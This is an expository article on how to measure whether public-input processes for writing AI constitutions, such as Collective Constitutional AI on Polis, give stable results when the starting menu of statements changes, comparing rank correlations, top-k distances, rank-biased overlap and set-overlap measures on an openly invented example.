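# Measuring how similar two sets of publicly chosen AI principles are

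## What is being compared, and why the measure matters

A few AI developers and research groups have asked members of the public how an AI system should behave and turned the answers into written rules for a model. In the most direct version, participants vote on a list of short sentences such as "The AI should be fair". The list is the *menu*, and each sentence on it is a *statement*. The statements with the broadest support, reworded if necessary, become *principles*, which are used as instructions for training. The full written set of principles is a *constitution*.

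Someone has to write at least the start of the menu of principles, and another person would have started it differently. If the winning principles change a good deal when the menu changes, they reflect the menu writer's choices as well as the public's opinions. *Stability* means how little the outcome changes when the menu changes. It can be tested by running the process on two menus and comparing the results. The comparison is hard because "the same result" has several meanings, each with its own measures, and the same pair of constitutions can be similar by one measure and different by another.

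### From votes to a trained model

The organisation that runs a process, its *convener*, usually starts the menu with some statements of its own, called *seeds*. On Polis, an open-source platform for this kind of voting, participants can then add statements, and the convener can reject them. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations and found that conveners wrote a median of 23 seeds, which made up 17.6% of the eventual menu in the median conversation. The software also affects which statements each participant sees, since few participants get through a long list. Polis chooses each participant's next statement by a weighted random draw. Under the formula its developers intended, a statement with ten agreements and no other votes has 121 times the weight of an otherwise similar statement with ten disagreements.

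Participants vote agree, disagree or pass, and the convener turns the votes into scores. The simplest score is the *endorsement rate*, the share of those voting on a statement who agree with it. Polis also offers *group-aware consensus*. To calculate it, the software sorts participants into opinion groups by their voting patterns, estimates each group's rate of agreement and multiplies the rates. If a group of 200 people agrees at 90% and a group of 100 at 60%, the endorsement rate is 80% but the group-aware consensus is 0.54, so a statement that a minority dislikes ranks lower. The convener then selects the top statements, rewords them as instructions and trains a model on them.

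Two runs can therefore differ in the scores, the selected set, the wording of the constitution and the behavior of the trained model. A difference in one of these need not produce a similar difference in the next. A statement well above the cutoff can lose five points of endorsement and still be selected, while one at the cutoff can be dropped after losing a single point. Constitutions with almost no sentences in common may produce models that behave in much the same way, and constitutions that differ in only one principle may produce models that respond differently to a user who describes chest pain.

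Practical considerations also affect what evaluators choose to compare. Comparing scores requires only the voting records, but it covers only statements that appeared in both votes. Comparing behavior captures what users ultimately experience, but it requires training or instructing a model twice, once with each set of principles.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented case is a public process that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran with the Collective Intelligence Project in 2023. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) described every stage in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without that filter had drawn spam. Participants used a modified version of Polis and could add a statement only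 after voting on 30 others, or on all the available statements if there were fewer than 30.

The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed statements that were duplicate, nonsensical, hateful, irrelevant or too garbled to understand, and rewrote others so they could be kept. That left 275, about a quarter of the number submitted. The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, although 38,252 divided by 1,002 is about 38. With either figure, a typical participant voted on no more than about one in seven of the remaining statements.

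Polis found two opinion groups. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and kept those above a cutoff. It set the cutoff so that the result would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution. Three people merged near-duplicates by hand, such as "AI should be easily understandable" and "The ai should give clear and concise answers." The team then rewrote each statement in the form that Constitutional AI requires, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." In this training method, a model uses written principles to compare responses, and its judgments replace some of those made by human raters.

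Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the 75 principles the process produced beside the 58 that the company had written itself. Huang and colleagues estimated that the two sets share roughly half of their concepts, and they trained a model on each set to see how the models differed. Both exercises compare the public's principles with the developer's, so they don't show what a second public run, from a different starting menu, would have produced.

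### The argument about the seeds

The process began with 21 seed statements, seven of them based on ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. The team wrote the rest to cover a range of views and tagged the seeds with labels such as "potentially controversial" to keep the spread even. One seed ranked the common good above individual preferences, and another ranked individual liberty above collective welfare. Huang and colleagues called the choice of seeds inherently subjective but thought it unlikely to have made a material difference, because there were 275 statements after moderation and only the first few voters would have been more likely to see the seeds. They did not test this with a different set of seeds, but they listed sensitivity analyses of their methodological choices as future work.

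Some of the evidence favors them. Participants wrote many of the same ideas without help. The seed "The AI shouldn't cause harm to the user or anyone else" was merged with "The AI should never be harmful to anyone", so a principle against harm would almost certainly have emerged anyway. Seeds also draw more disagreement, at least on Polis in general. In Gelauff's data, 29.4% of votes on opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17.0% on participants' statements. That finding is observational, and Gelauff warns that establishing causes would take a controlled trial.

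However, nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word among the 75 principles, including those on torture and slavery, on threats to humanity and on giving information without confidence in it. This does not prove that the seeds changed the outcome, since participants might have proposed equivalents. But a seed could affect the outcome even without winning votes. Moderators removed duplicates, so if a participant put a seed's idea in other words, that version could be removed and the convener's wording kept. Seeds also show people what a statement looks like. The team used them because participants in pilots without seeds were often confused and proposed things outside the scope. The argument from dilution concerns how many people saw the seeds, and does not address how reading them affected what the earliest voters wrote. *Democratic summary of public opinions in free-response surveys*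 (2019) is more cautious about seeds, noting that they can widen a respondent's frame of reference but can also bias the result.

The question matters more now that other researchers use the 2023 constitution to evaluate models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests a way to make the people whose feedback trains a model resemble the US adult population, and it ranks the resulting models by how well their answers fit the 75 principles. If different seeds would have produced different principles, those models might also have ranked differently.

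### How later projects report their outcomes

Public-input work since then has not settled on a common form of outcome or a common way to compare two outcomes. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of a series of prompts. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behavior, and reported that people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec and adopted some of them. The prompts set what people could respond to, as a menu does, and OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of prompts had shaped the feedback. It also tried two automated methods of drafting changes and found "substantial overlap" between their proposals, but gave no figure and no rule for deciding when two proposals match.

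Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, chose an outcome that is much easier to compare. Their 746 participants took part in three kinds of process, including direct discussion and representation by an AI agent, and each process ended in a budget divided among four AI-policy priorities. The difference between any two budgets can be measured in percentage points because the priorities were fixed in advance. If one budget had a different priority in place of one of the four, the two budgets would no longer divide money among the same things.

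*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on the measure. The researchers built two constitutions of ten principles each. They used an existing method to infer the first from people's choices between pairs of responses. The second drew on the reasons people gave for such choices and on what survey respondents said they wanted from AI in general. When 50 people rated principles one at a time, principles from the two sources scored about the same on personal agreement and on six of seven quality criteria. But when 51 other people saw the constitutions whole, 41 preferred the second for themselves.

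The models trained on the two constitutions also look similar on one measure and different on another. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, they scored 62.4% and 62.1%, a gap within the margin of error. But when the researchers coded the models' answers to 100 hostile prompts, they found harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of one model's responses and 37% of the other's. An evaluator with only the single-principle ratings and the knowledge test would have called the two constitutions interchangeable. Because the constitutions came from different methods as well as partly different data, the study does not test stability under a change of menu.

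A search of recent preprints, which was not exhaustive, found no study that ran one public process on two menus and compared the resulting principles. The closest was *Habermolt* (Low and colleagues, 2026), in which AI representatives rank candidate statements and the experiments vary where the candidates come from. In one version, a language model writes 15 statements, each meant to take a different approach and appeal to a different coalition. In another, the agents take turns reading the pool so far and adding a statement that reflects their own opinion. Low and colleagues wanted to know whether bias in the generator still matters once the agents do the ranking. This is close to the question about seeds, except that AI agents vote instead of people.

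*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) offers a more distant parallel, from committees of AI models that deliberate for 20 rounds. With every source of randomness switched off, exact reruns were identical, but rephrasing or reformatting the scenario without changing its meaning still made the deliberations diverge. We don't know whether a human public would react similarly to rewording.

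### An invented example

There is no real pair of runs to apply the methods to, so every figure in this example is invented. A convener runs the same process twice, each time with a menu of ten statements, and the two menus share eight statements. In each run, the five statements with the highest endorsement rates become principles.

| Statement | Menu A (% agree) | Menu B (% agree) |
|---|---|---|
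| Tell the truth | 94 | 93 |
| Protect privacy | 86 | 85 |
| Do not help break the law | 80 | 77 |
| Admit when unsure | 78 | 79 |
| Present all sides | 74 | 73 |
| Be friendly | 66 | 67 |
| Be creative | 52 | 50 |
| Be brief | 45 | 46 |
| Be easy to use for people with disabilities | 90 | not on menu |
| Do not give medical advice | 82 | not on menu |
| Be accessible to disabled users | not on menu | 89 |
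| Give medical advice | not on menu | 81 |

The two selected sets, in order of endorsement, are these:

| Place | Selected under menu A | Selected under menu B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tell the truth | Tell the truth |
| 2 | Be easy to use for people with disabilities | Be accessible to disabled users |
| 3 | Protect privacy | Protect privacy |
| 4 | Do not give medical advice | Give medical advice |
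| 5 | Do not help break the law | Admit when unsure |

How similar the two lists seem depends on how they are compared. Only the truth and privacy principles appear on both lists in the same words. Comparing by topic may suggest that very little has changed, because accessibility comes second and medical advice fourth on both. Yet if a user asked about the dose of a medicine, a model trained on one list could answer while a model trained on the other refused.

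The accessibility statements are a *rewording*, since they make the same demand in different words. They drew almost the same support, and most people would want a measure of stability to treat them as unchanged.

The two principles on medical advice are a *reversal*, a pair on the same topic that require opposite conduct. They drew 82% and 81% agreement, but neither run offered voters both principles. If the same people had voted in both runs with these results, at least 63% of them would have agreed with both. One principle may make people think of a chatbot acting as a doctor, and the other of a chatbot that refuses to explain a rash. Participants in these processes also tend to agree with statements. In Gelauff's data, more than four in five statements drew more agreement than disagreement.

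Two statements with nearly equal scores traded fifth place. Under menu A, "do not help break the law" led "admit when unsure" by 80 to 78; under menu B, it trailed by 77 to 79. Both statements were on both menus, and more than three-quarters of voters supported each one both times. Yet the model gets a rule about the law only from the menu A run. The change of menu may have caused this difference, or it may be ordinary noise near the cutoff. To tell which, we would need to know how much the scores would have moved if the convener had run menu A twice.

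## Comparing scores and rankings of statements

An evaluator can compare two runs using only the vote scores, before anyone has selected a principle. The simplest way is to subtract each statement's score in one run from its score in the other. In the invented example, eight statements appear on both menus, and their endorsement rates differ by 1.4 percentage points on average. The largest difference is three points, for "do not help break the law". The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.996, where 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship.

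If every statement had scored ten points lower under menu B, the correlation would be the same, but the average difference would be 10.6 points. Whether such a drop matters depends on how the convener selects principles. With a fixed cutoff of 75%, menu B would yield three principles instead of six. A convener who takes the top five would get the same five as before, because only the order counts, and this is the case rank correlations are meant for.

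### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

To calculate Kendall's tau, an evaluator takes every pair of statements and checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order. Pairs in the same order are concordant and pairs in opposite orders are discordant. With N statements, C concordant pairs and D discordant ones, Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, give the formula as

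tau = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2)

Eight statements make 28 pairs. Only "do not help break the law" and "admit when unsure" changed places, so tau is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93. Tau runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for identical rankings. It equals 2p − 1, where p is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the same order in both rankings. Here p is 27/28, or 96%.

Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks instead of scores. Without ties it equals 1 − 6S/(N(N² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Two statements moved one place each, so S is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/504, or 0.98. Squaring makes one long move lower rho more than several short ones. If one of the eight statements fell three places, rho would be 0.86, whereas three separate swaps of neighbors would give 0.93. Tau would be 0.79 in both cases, since each produces three discordant pairs.

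Yilmaz and colleagues report that researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, often call two rankings "effectively equivalent" if tau is at least 0.9. The example meets this threshold, but the threshold is much stricter for short menus than for long ones. With eight statements, a second discordant pair would lower tau to 0.86, below the threshold. With 275 statements, the number on the moderated menu in Collective Constitutional AI, the public's favorite could fall to last place and tau would still be 0.99 if nothing else changed.

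### Ties

Long menus also produce ties. If a convener rounds endorsement rates to whole percentages, there are only 101 possible scores, so some of 275 statements must share a score. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) describes two standard ways of adapting tau to handle ties. If the two statements that changed places had both scored 78% under menu B, there would be 27 concordant pairs, no discordant pairs and one tie.

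The first version, tau-a, averages tau over all the ways of breaking the tie, which gives 27/28, or 0.96. It suits comparisons in which one ranking is a reference and the other is an attempt to reproduce it. The second, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Its denominator is the square root of the product of the two rankings' untied pair counts, so tau-b is 27/√(28 × 27), or 0.98. If both runs tied the same two statements and agreed on everything else, tau-b would be 1. Tau-b is usually the better choice here because neither menu is a reference for the other.

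The evaluator should not let a spreadsheet break ties by statement number or alphabetical order. Doing so would put tied statements in the same order in both runs and make the runs look more alike than the votes justify.

### What the correlations leave out

Both coefficients require two rankings of the same items, so they leave out the four statements found on only one menu. These include the second and fourth principles on each selected list. The tau of 0.93 therefore does not reflect the two opposite principles on medical advice, which are the most consequential difference between the runs. Two menus of 100 statements that shared only ten could have a tau of 1, regardless of how the other 90 on each menu ranked.

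Treating similar statements as the same brings missing statements back into the comparison, but it can raise the score even when the statements should not be merged. Merging the two accessibility statements is reasonable. It gives nine shared statements and raises tau to 0.94. If the evaluator also merges the two statements on medical advice, because they share a topic and rank fourth on both menus, tau rises to 0.96, even though this merger is a serious mistake.

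The other weakness is that tau and rho fall by the same amount wherever in the ranking two neighbouring statements swap places. If "be creative" and "be brief" had swapped at the bottom, instead of the statements on the law and on uncertainty, tau would still be 0.93 and rho 0.98. The bottom two statements rank too low to be selected, so that swap would not have changed which principles were selected, whereas the actual swap removed one about the law.

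Yilmaz and colleagues found the same problem in rankings of search systems. They used data from the TREC 8 evaluation campaign to compare a ranking based on full judgments of search results with one based on fewer judgments. Tau was 0.898 for all the systems, almost at the conventional threshold, and 0.909 for the ten worst. For the ten best it was only 0.156, so the ranking based on fewer judgments was a poor guide to which system was best.

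Their remedy, AP correlation, compares each item only with those ranked above it. For each position from the second down, the evaluator finds the share of higher items that the reference ranking also places above the item there, then averages the shares and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. Errors near the top lower the score more because they have fewer items above them. In the running example, with menu A's ranking as the reference, the actual swap gives 0.90 and the swap at the bottom would give 0.96.

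Swapping the first two statements, though, would give 0.71 without changing which statements the convener selects. Measures that favor the top are designed for people who read search results from the top down. A convener who selects five statements is concerned instead with the boundary between fifth and sixth place. Kumar and Vassilvitskii's *Generalized Distances between Rankings* extends Kendall's tau with weights for positions and individual items. An evaluator could use such weights to make a swap across the cutoff count more, or to give a statement about medical advice more influence than one about friendliness, but would then need to justify the weights.

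### Comparing only the top of each list

Another approach compares the selected lists and allows for items that appear on only one. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) adapts Kendall's tau to do this. A top-k list is the first k items of a ranking, here the five principles from each run. The method assigns a penalty to every pair of principles drawn from the two lists combined, using the rules below, and the sum of the penalties is the distance between the lists.

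| Kind of pair | Penalty | Pairs in the example | Sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles on both lists | 1 if the order differs, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both on one list, one of them on the other | 1 if the one missing from the other list ranks higher, otherwise 0 | 12 | 2 |
| One only on the first list, one only on the second | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Both on one list, neither on the other | 0 (optimistic) or ½ (neutral) | 6 | 0 or 3 |

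The last rule requires a choice because the second list does not give the order of two items that are both missing from it. The example totals 11 under the optimistic rule and 14 under the neutral one. The maximums, for two lists of five with nothing in common, are 25 and 35, so the distance as a share of the maximum is 0.44 or 0.40. An evaluator who had seen only the tau of 0.93 would probably have expected a smaller distance.

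The penalties rest on the assumption that a missing item ranks below everything on the list. This is often a fair guess for search engines but frequently not for menus, where a statement may be missing only because nobody had the chance to vote on it. Ten of the 11 penalties under the optimistic rule involve a principle that was not on the other menu. Only the remaining one, for the pair about the law and uncertainty, reflects a change in how voters ordered two statements. The distance of 0.44 is therefore a reasonable measure of whether the selected lists changed, but very weak evidence of whether opinions did.

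Rewording also has a large effect. The two accessibility principles count as different items, and merging them reduces the optimistic distance from 0.44 to 0.16.

Fagin and colleagues also adapted Spearman's footrule, which adds up the number of places each item has moved. An item missing from one list is given place k + 1, which is sixth here. The distance in the example is 14 out of a possible 30, or 0.47. They prove that the footrule and the Kendall distances stay within constant multiples of one another, however long the lists, and argue that users therefore need not worry much about which to pick. This advice is sound for finding a good compromise among several rankings, one of the uses they describe, but it is less reassuring for an evaluator who has set a limit in advance. With a maximum distance of 0.45, the example would pass under either Kendall rule but fail under the footrule.

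### Average overlap and rank-biased overlap

Overlap measures use the share of items that two ranked lists have in common, rather than penalties for pairs. The evaluator calculates this share for the first item on each list, then the first two, the first three and so on. The share at each depth is called the *agreement*.

| Depth | Principles in common | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | truth | 1 |
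| 2 | truth | 1/2 |
| 3 | truth, privacy | 2/3 |
| 4 | truth, privacy | 1/2 |
| 5 | truth, privacy | 2/5 |

The *average overlap* is the mean of the five shares, 0.61. A principle near the top affects more of these shares than one near the bottom, so agreement near the top counts more.

Average overlap depends on where the evaluator stops. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, proposed *rank-biased overlap* for lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items. It is a weighted average of agreement at every depth, with weights that shrink by a constant factor p, the *persistence*, at each step:

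RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A₁ is the agreement at depth 1, A₂ at depth 2, and so on. The infinite series continues past the end of the lists, so evaluators usually report an extrapolated score, which assumes that agreement stays at its last known level at all further depths. For lists of five, this score equals the sum of the first five terms plus p⁵A₅.

With p at 0.9, the five known terms contribute 0.262 and the extrapolation adds 0.236, for a score of 0.50. With p at 0.5, the known terms contribute 0.752 and the extrapolation adds 0.013, for a score of 0.76. The same lists therefore appear to agree moderately when p is 0.9 and fairly strongly when p is 0.5.

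Webber and colleagues also provide lower and upper bounds, which show how much a score could vary depending on the unseen part of the lists. The lower bound assumes that the lists share nothing further, and the upper bound assumes that the unseen parts agree as much as possible. In the example, the range is 0.37 to 0.82 when p is 0.9, but only 0.76 to 0.78 when p is 0.5.

If the full voting records are available, the evaluator does not need to guess how the lists continue. Each menu contains ten statements and the two menus share eight, so agreement rises to 0.8 at depth 10. Extending the calculation to all ten statements raises the score at p = 0.9 from 0.50 to 0.72. Both scores are correct, but the first describes the selected principles and assumes that the lists continue in the same way, while the second describes the menus and counts agreement on statements that nobody selected. A published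 score should therefore come with the depth as well as the value of p.

### What the choice of p means

Rank-biased overlap is based on an imaginary reader who starts at the top of a list and, after each item, continues with probability p. The expected number of items read is 1/(1 − p), so Corsi and Urbano used values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 to represent readers who look at 5, 10 and 20 results. At 0.5, the expected number is two. Only the first item counts as p approaches 0, and the weights become almost equal as p approaches 1 (Cheng and Deng, 2025, *An Order-Sensitive Conflict Measure for Random Permutation Sets*).

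Choosing p for a constitution therefore means deciding how much more the top principles matter than the rest. With p = 0.5, the first two depths carry 75% of the weight. With p = 0.9, they carry 19%, and depths beyond the fifth carry 59%. One defensible rule is to set p so that the expected depth equals the number of principles, which gives p = 0.8 for five principles and about 0.987 for 75. With p = 0.8, the example scores 0.58.

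Another invented case shows how much this decision matters. Suppose a second run selected the same five principles as menu A but in the opposite order.

| Lists compared | Average overlap | RBO, p = 0.9 | RBO, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu A's five and menu B's five | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Menu A's five and the same five reversed | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.15 |

With p at 0.9, the reversed list is closer to menu A's list than the other list is, but with p at 0.5 it is much further away. An evaluator who picks p after seeing the results can therefore choose which pair looks more stable. If training gives all principles equal weight, their order makes no difference and the reversed list is the same constitution, yet it doesn't score 1 on any of these measures.

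Ties require a decision too. Suppose again that the statements on the law and on uncertainty tied at 78% under menu B, this time for fifth place. Agreement at depth 5 then depends on the rule:

| Treatment of the tie | Agreement at depth 5 |
|---|---|
| Put "admit when unsure" first | 0.40 |
| Average over both orders | 0.50 |
| Average, corrected for lost information | 0.53 |
| Count both statements as fifth | 0.55 |
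| Put "do not help break the law" first | 0.60 |

Webber and colleagues count tied items as sharing the higher place. Corsi and Urbano recommend that rule only if the items really are equal. If the tie means that their order is unknown, they recommend one of the two averages. Clarke, Vtyurina and Smucker (2020), in *Assessing top-k preferences*, use whichever order of the tied items gives the highest similarity, which here is 0.60. They were scoring search engines against a set of equally good ideal rankings, so it made sense not to penalize an engine for choosing one of them. In a test of stability, the same rule would favor a finding of no change.

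A tie between two endorsement rates usually reflects rounding or a limited number of votes, so averaging is the better default. The choice can matter. In Corsi and Urbano's tests on search results, the treatment of ties changed about 12% of scores by more than 0.01, and in simulated rankings with about half the items tied, it changed roughly 70% by more than 0.01.

### When the score itself depends on the menu

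The scores so far have been endorsement rates, which depend only on the votes on the statement being scored. Group-aware consensus, the score used in Collective Constitutional AI, also depends on votes on the other statements, because those votes determine the opinion groups.

Huang and colleagues used Polis's standard method to find the groups. Principal components analysis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes, and k-means clustering then groups participants who are close together on it. If a second menu has more statements about free speech and fewer about accessibility, participants may end up in different places on the map and in different groups. A statement's score can then change even if every participant votes on it as before.

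Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and 86% of one and 85% of the other agree with a statement. The statement's group-aware consensus is 0.86 × 0.85, or 0.731. Now suppose a different menu produces two new groups, also equal in size, in which 95% and 76% agree. The score falls to 0.722, although overall agreement is still 85.5%. The cutoff in Collective Constitutional AI worked out at 0.723, so the statement would have become a principle with the first grouping but not with the second.

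With two equal groups, the score is the square of the overall agreement rate minus the square of half the gap between the groups. A small gap therefore barely lowers the score, while a large one lowers it considerably. The number of groups affects the score even more. A statement with 85.5% agreement in every group scores 0.731 with two groups and 0.625 with three. An evaluator who subtracted one run's scores from the other's could mistake the effect of an additional group for a drop in support.

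Rankings are less affected by this, because an additional group lowers the scores of most statements together. Huang and colleagues' cutoff would also have moved, since they set it to yield 95 distinct ideas. But regrouping can still change the order, because a statement's score falls more if the new groups disagree about it. The median score was 0.70, so the cutoff fell in the middle of the range, where a small change could move a statement across it.

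An evaluator can distinguish changes in grouping from changes in opinion by also calculating endorsement rates. If those rates are steady while the consensus scores move, the change in grouping is the cause. Another option is to form the groups in both runs using only votes on the shared statements. Groups fixed in advance, for example by age or region, would not depend on which statements were offered, but they could miss the divisions that Polis is designed to find.

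Part of the effect can be measured without a new vote. Huang and colleagues published their anonymized voting data and code, so anyone can delete some statements, form the groups again and count how many of the remaining statements cross the cutoff. This would show how sensitive the grouping is to these deletions, but not how people would have voted on statements they never saw.

### When to use a rank measure

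Rank correlation works best when the two menus share most of their statements, including most of those that were selected. Anyone reporting tau should therefore also report how many of the statements and selected principles it covers. In the running example, it covers eight of the 12 different statements but only three of the five principles in each set. If a convener reran a menu of 275 statements and changed only 21 seed statements, tau would cover over 90% of each menu and would usefully summarize how the change affected the ranking of the other statements. If participants wrote most of the statements afresh in each run, there might be too few exact matches to rank.

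Scores and ranks also matter more if they still have an effect after selection. Huang and colleagues considered keeping every statement and using its score to set how often training would draw on it, which would remove the cutoff. If training drew on statements in proportion to their endorsement rates, "do not help break the law" would get 10.7% of the draws under menu A and 10.4% under menu B, instead of being a principle in one run and absent from the other. The differences between these shares would measure stability better than tau, which ignores how large the differences are.

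Huang and colleagues instead used a cutoff to select principles. Once a convener does this and weights the selected principles equally, the order of statements on either side of the cutoff doesn't affect the model. Tau can then be high mostly because the rankings agree on the order of unused statements, and rank-biased overlap can be low for two identical sets whose principles are in different orders.

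## Comparing which statements were selected

When a convener selects principles with a cutoff and weights them equally, it is natural to compare the selected sets. In the running example, the two sets of five share only the principles on truth and privacy.

### Ways to count the overlap

The *shared fraction* is the number of items two sets have in common divided by the size of one set, here 2/5, or 0.40. The *Jaccard index* divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both sets. The two sets contain eight distinct principles, so the index is 2/8, or 0.25.

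*Hamming distance* is the number of items that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Each set here has three principles that the other lacks, so the distance is six. *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) gives the general formula as the sum of the two sets' sizes minus twice the number of shared items. Some researchers use half this figure. Boehmer, Glessen and Peters (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*, count only the members of one set that are missing from the other, which would give three here, so a published distance needs to include its definition.

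For two sets of five, the possible values are these:

| Principles in both sets | Shared fraction | Jaccard index | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10 |

Replacing one principle in one of two identical sets lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.67 if each set has five principles, but only to 0.97 if each has 75. Almost any pair of short constitutions would therefore fall below a threshold that is sensible for long ones.

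When two sets differ in size, the fraction they share depends on which set is the denominator. Suppose again that every statement scored ten points lower under menu B and that the convener used a fixed cutoff of 75%. Menu A would yield six principles and menu B three, with truth and privacy in both sets. Those two principles are a third of menu A's set and two-thirds of menu B's. The Jaccard index is 2/7, or 0.29. The *overlap coefficient* divides the number of shared principles by the size of the smaller set, which gives 2/3, or 0.67.

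The overlap coefficient is the fraction of the shorter list that also appears on the longer one. It equals 1 whenever the longer list contains all of the shorter one, so a constitution of three principles taken from a list of 75 would score 1 even though it omits the other 72. The Jaccard index for that pair is 0.04. Publishing both figures, along with the sizes of the sets, makes such omissions clear.

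The choice of denominator matters even for an informal estimate. Huang and colleagues estimated a 50% overlap between the public's constitution and Anthropic's but did not specify the denominator. Each constitution contained 95 distinct ideas. If half the ideas in each also appeared in the other, the two would share about 48 ideas and the Jaccard index would be 0.33. If 50% were the Jaccard index, they would share about 63.

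### Why tau was 0.93 and the Jaccard index is 0.25

Both figures are correct. Tau covers the eight statements that appeared on both menus, four of which were not selected for either set. Agreement about those four raises tau but has no effect on the Jaccard index.

The Jaccard index, unlike tau, also counts the four selected principles that were on only one menu. Two of these are the accessibility principles, which are worded differently. The only other difference between the sets is that the law and uncertainty principles switched order. The switch affected only one of the 28 pairs used to calculate tau, but it happened at the cutoff, so each set includes one principle that the other lacks.

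An evaluator can separate the effect of missing statements from the effect of the votes by repeating the calculation with only the statements on both menus. Each run selected three of these statements, and the runs had two in common, so the Jaccard index rises from 0.25 to 0.50 and the shared fraction from 0.40 to 0.67. The lower figures are the right ones for judging how much the written constitution changed, but the higher ones are fairer to the voters, who could not select a statement that was not on their menu.

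### Single comparisons and averages

If two sets have the same size k, any of these measures can be calculated from any other. With s shared items, the Jaccard index J is s/(2k − s), which rearranges to s = 2kJ/(1 + J). The Hamming distance H is 2k − 2s. Substituting for s gives

H = 2k(1 − J)/(1 + J)

In the example this is 10 × 0.75/1.25, or 6, as before. For sets of a given size, a higher Jaccard index always means a lower Hamming distance and a higher shared fraction, so the measures rank individual pairs in the same order.

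The relation is nonlinear, however. Zimet, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon (2026), in *Query-Based Committee Selection*, give the Hamming distance as 2k(1 − J) and conclude that the two measures differ only by a linear rescaling. Their formula gives 7.5 for the running example, but a count of principles must be a whole number. The formula is correct only when the sets are identical or share no principles. Their results don't depend on it, because they report Hamming distances directly, but anyone who relied on it when averaging several comparisons could be misled.

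Suppose an evaluator reruns two processes, P and Q, twice each and compares every rerun with the original set of ten principles.

| | Principles shared | Mean shared fraction | Mean Jaccard index | Mean Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process P | 10 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Process Q | 6 and 5 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 9 |

Q is more stable by the mean shared fraction and the mean Hamming distance, but P is more stable by the mean Jaccard index. The results differ because the Jaccard index rises by only 0.33 as the shared fraction goes from 0 to 0.5, then by another 0.67 as the fraction goes from 0.5 to 1. P's perfect match therefore contributes a lot to its mean Jaccard index.

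Averaging the shared fraction is easier to defend, because the average equals the share of principles that survived, counted over all the reruns (11 out of 20 for Q and 10 out of 20 for P). But no average describes P well, because it reproduced its constitution exactly in one rerun and lost all of it in the other. With only a few reruns, an evaluator can list the individual results instead of averaging them.

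### How a cutoff enlarges small differences

In the running example, shifts of three points and one point were enough to replace the law principle with the one on uncertainty. If the law principle had stayed, the two sets would have shared three principles and the Jaccard index would have been 0.43 instead of 0.25.

A set measure also doesn't reflect how far a statement fell below the cutoff. Huang and colleagues list "AI should be an ordained minister" among the statements they left out for low overall agreement. A comparison of sets treats it the same as a statement that missed the cutoff by a thousandth.

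In Collective Constitutional AI, the group-aware consensus cutoff of 0.723 was close to the median score of 0.70, although scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96. If both opinion groups agree with a statement at the same rate, a score of 0.723 requires 85.0% agreement and 0.70 requires 83.7%. On that assumption, a statement with the median score fell short of the cutoff by about 1.4 percentage points of agreement.

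The votes were too few to measure differences that small. The 38,252 votes come to about 139 for each of the 275 statements. When the true rate of agreement is 85%, the standard error of a rate measured from 139 votes, meaning the typical error due to who happened to vote, is

√(0.85 × 0.15/139) = 0.030

or three percentage points. The consensus score is less certain still, because it multiplies two rates that each come from only some of the votes. With two groups of equal size its standard error is about 0.05, more than twice the gap between the median and the cutoff. These are averages, and a statement that a participant submitted late may have had far fewer than 139 votes.

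Errors of this size can change which statements are selected even if the menu and public opinion stay the same. A statement whose true score is exactly at a fixed cutoff has a 50% chance of selection in each run, so two runs with the same menu but new participants would disagree about it half the time. The disagreement rate would be about 27% for a statement one standard error above the cutoff and about 4% at two standard errors. Adding votes reduces the error only slowly. Even if all 1,002 participants had voted on every statement, the standard error at 85% agreement would have been 1.1 points.

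### Where the cutoff came from

Huang and colleagues had not modified their training algorithms for the public's principles, and they thought training was more likely to succeed if the new constitution resembled Anthropic's in length and density of ideas. They therefore matched the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. Two people separately split the public's statements into distinct ideas and settled their disagreements by consensus. The team then went down the ranking until it had 95 ideas. They acknowledge that the threshold had no "true" reference point.

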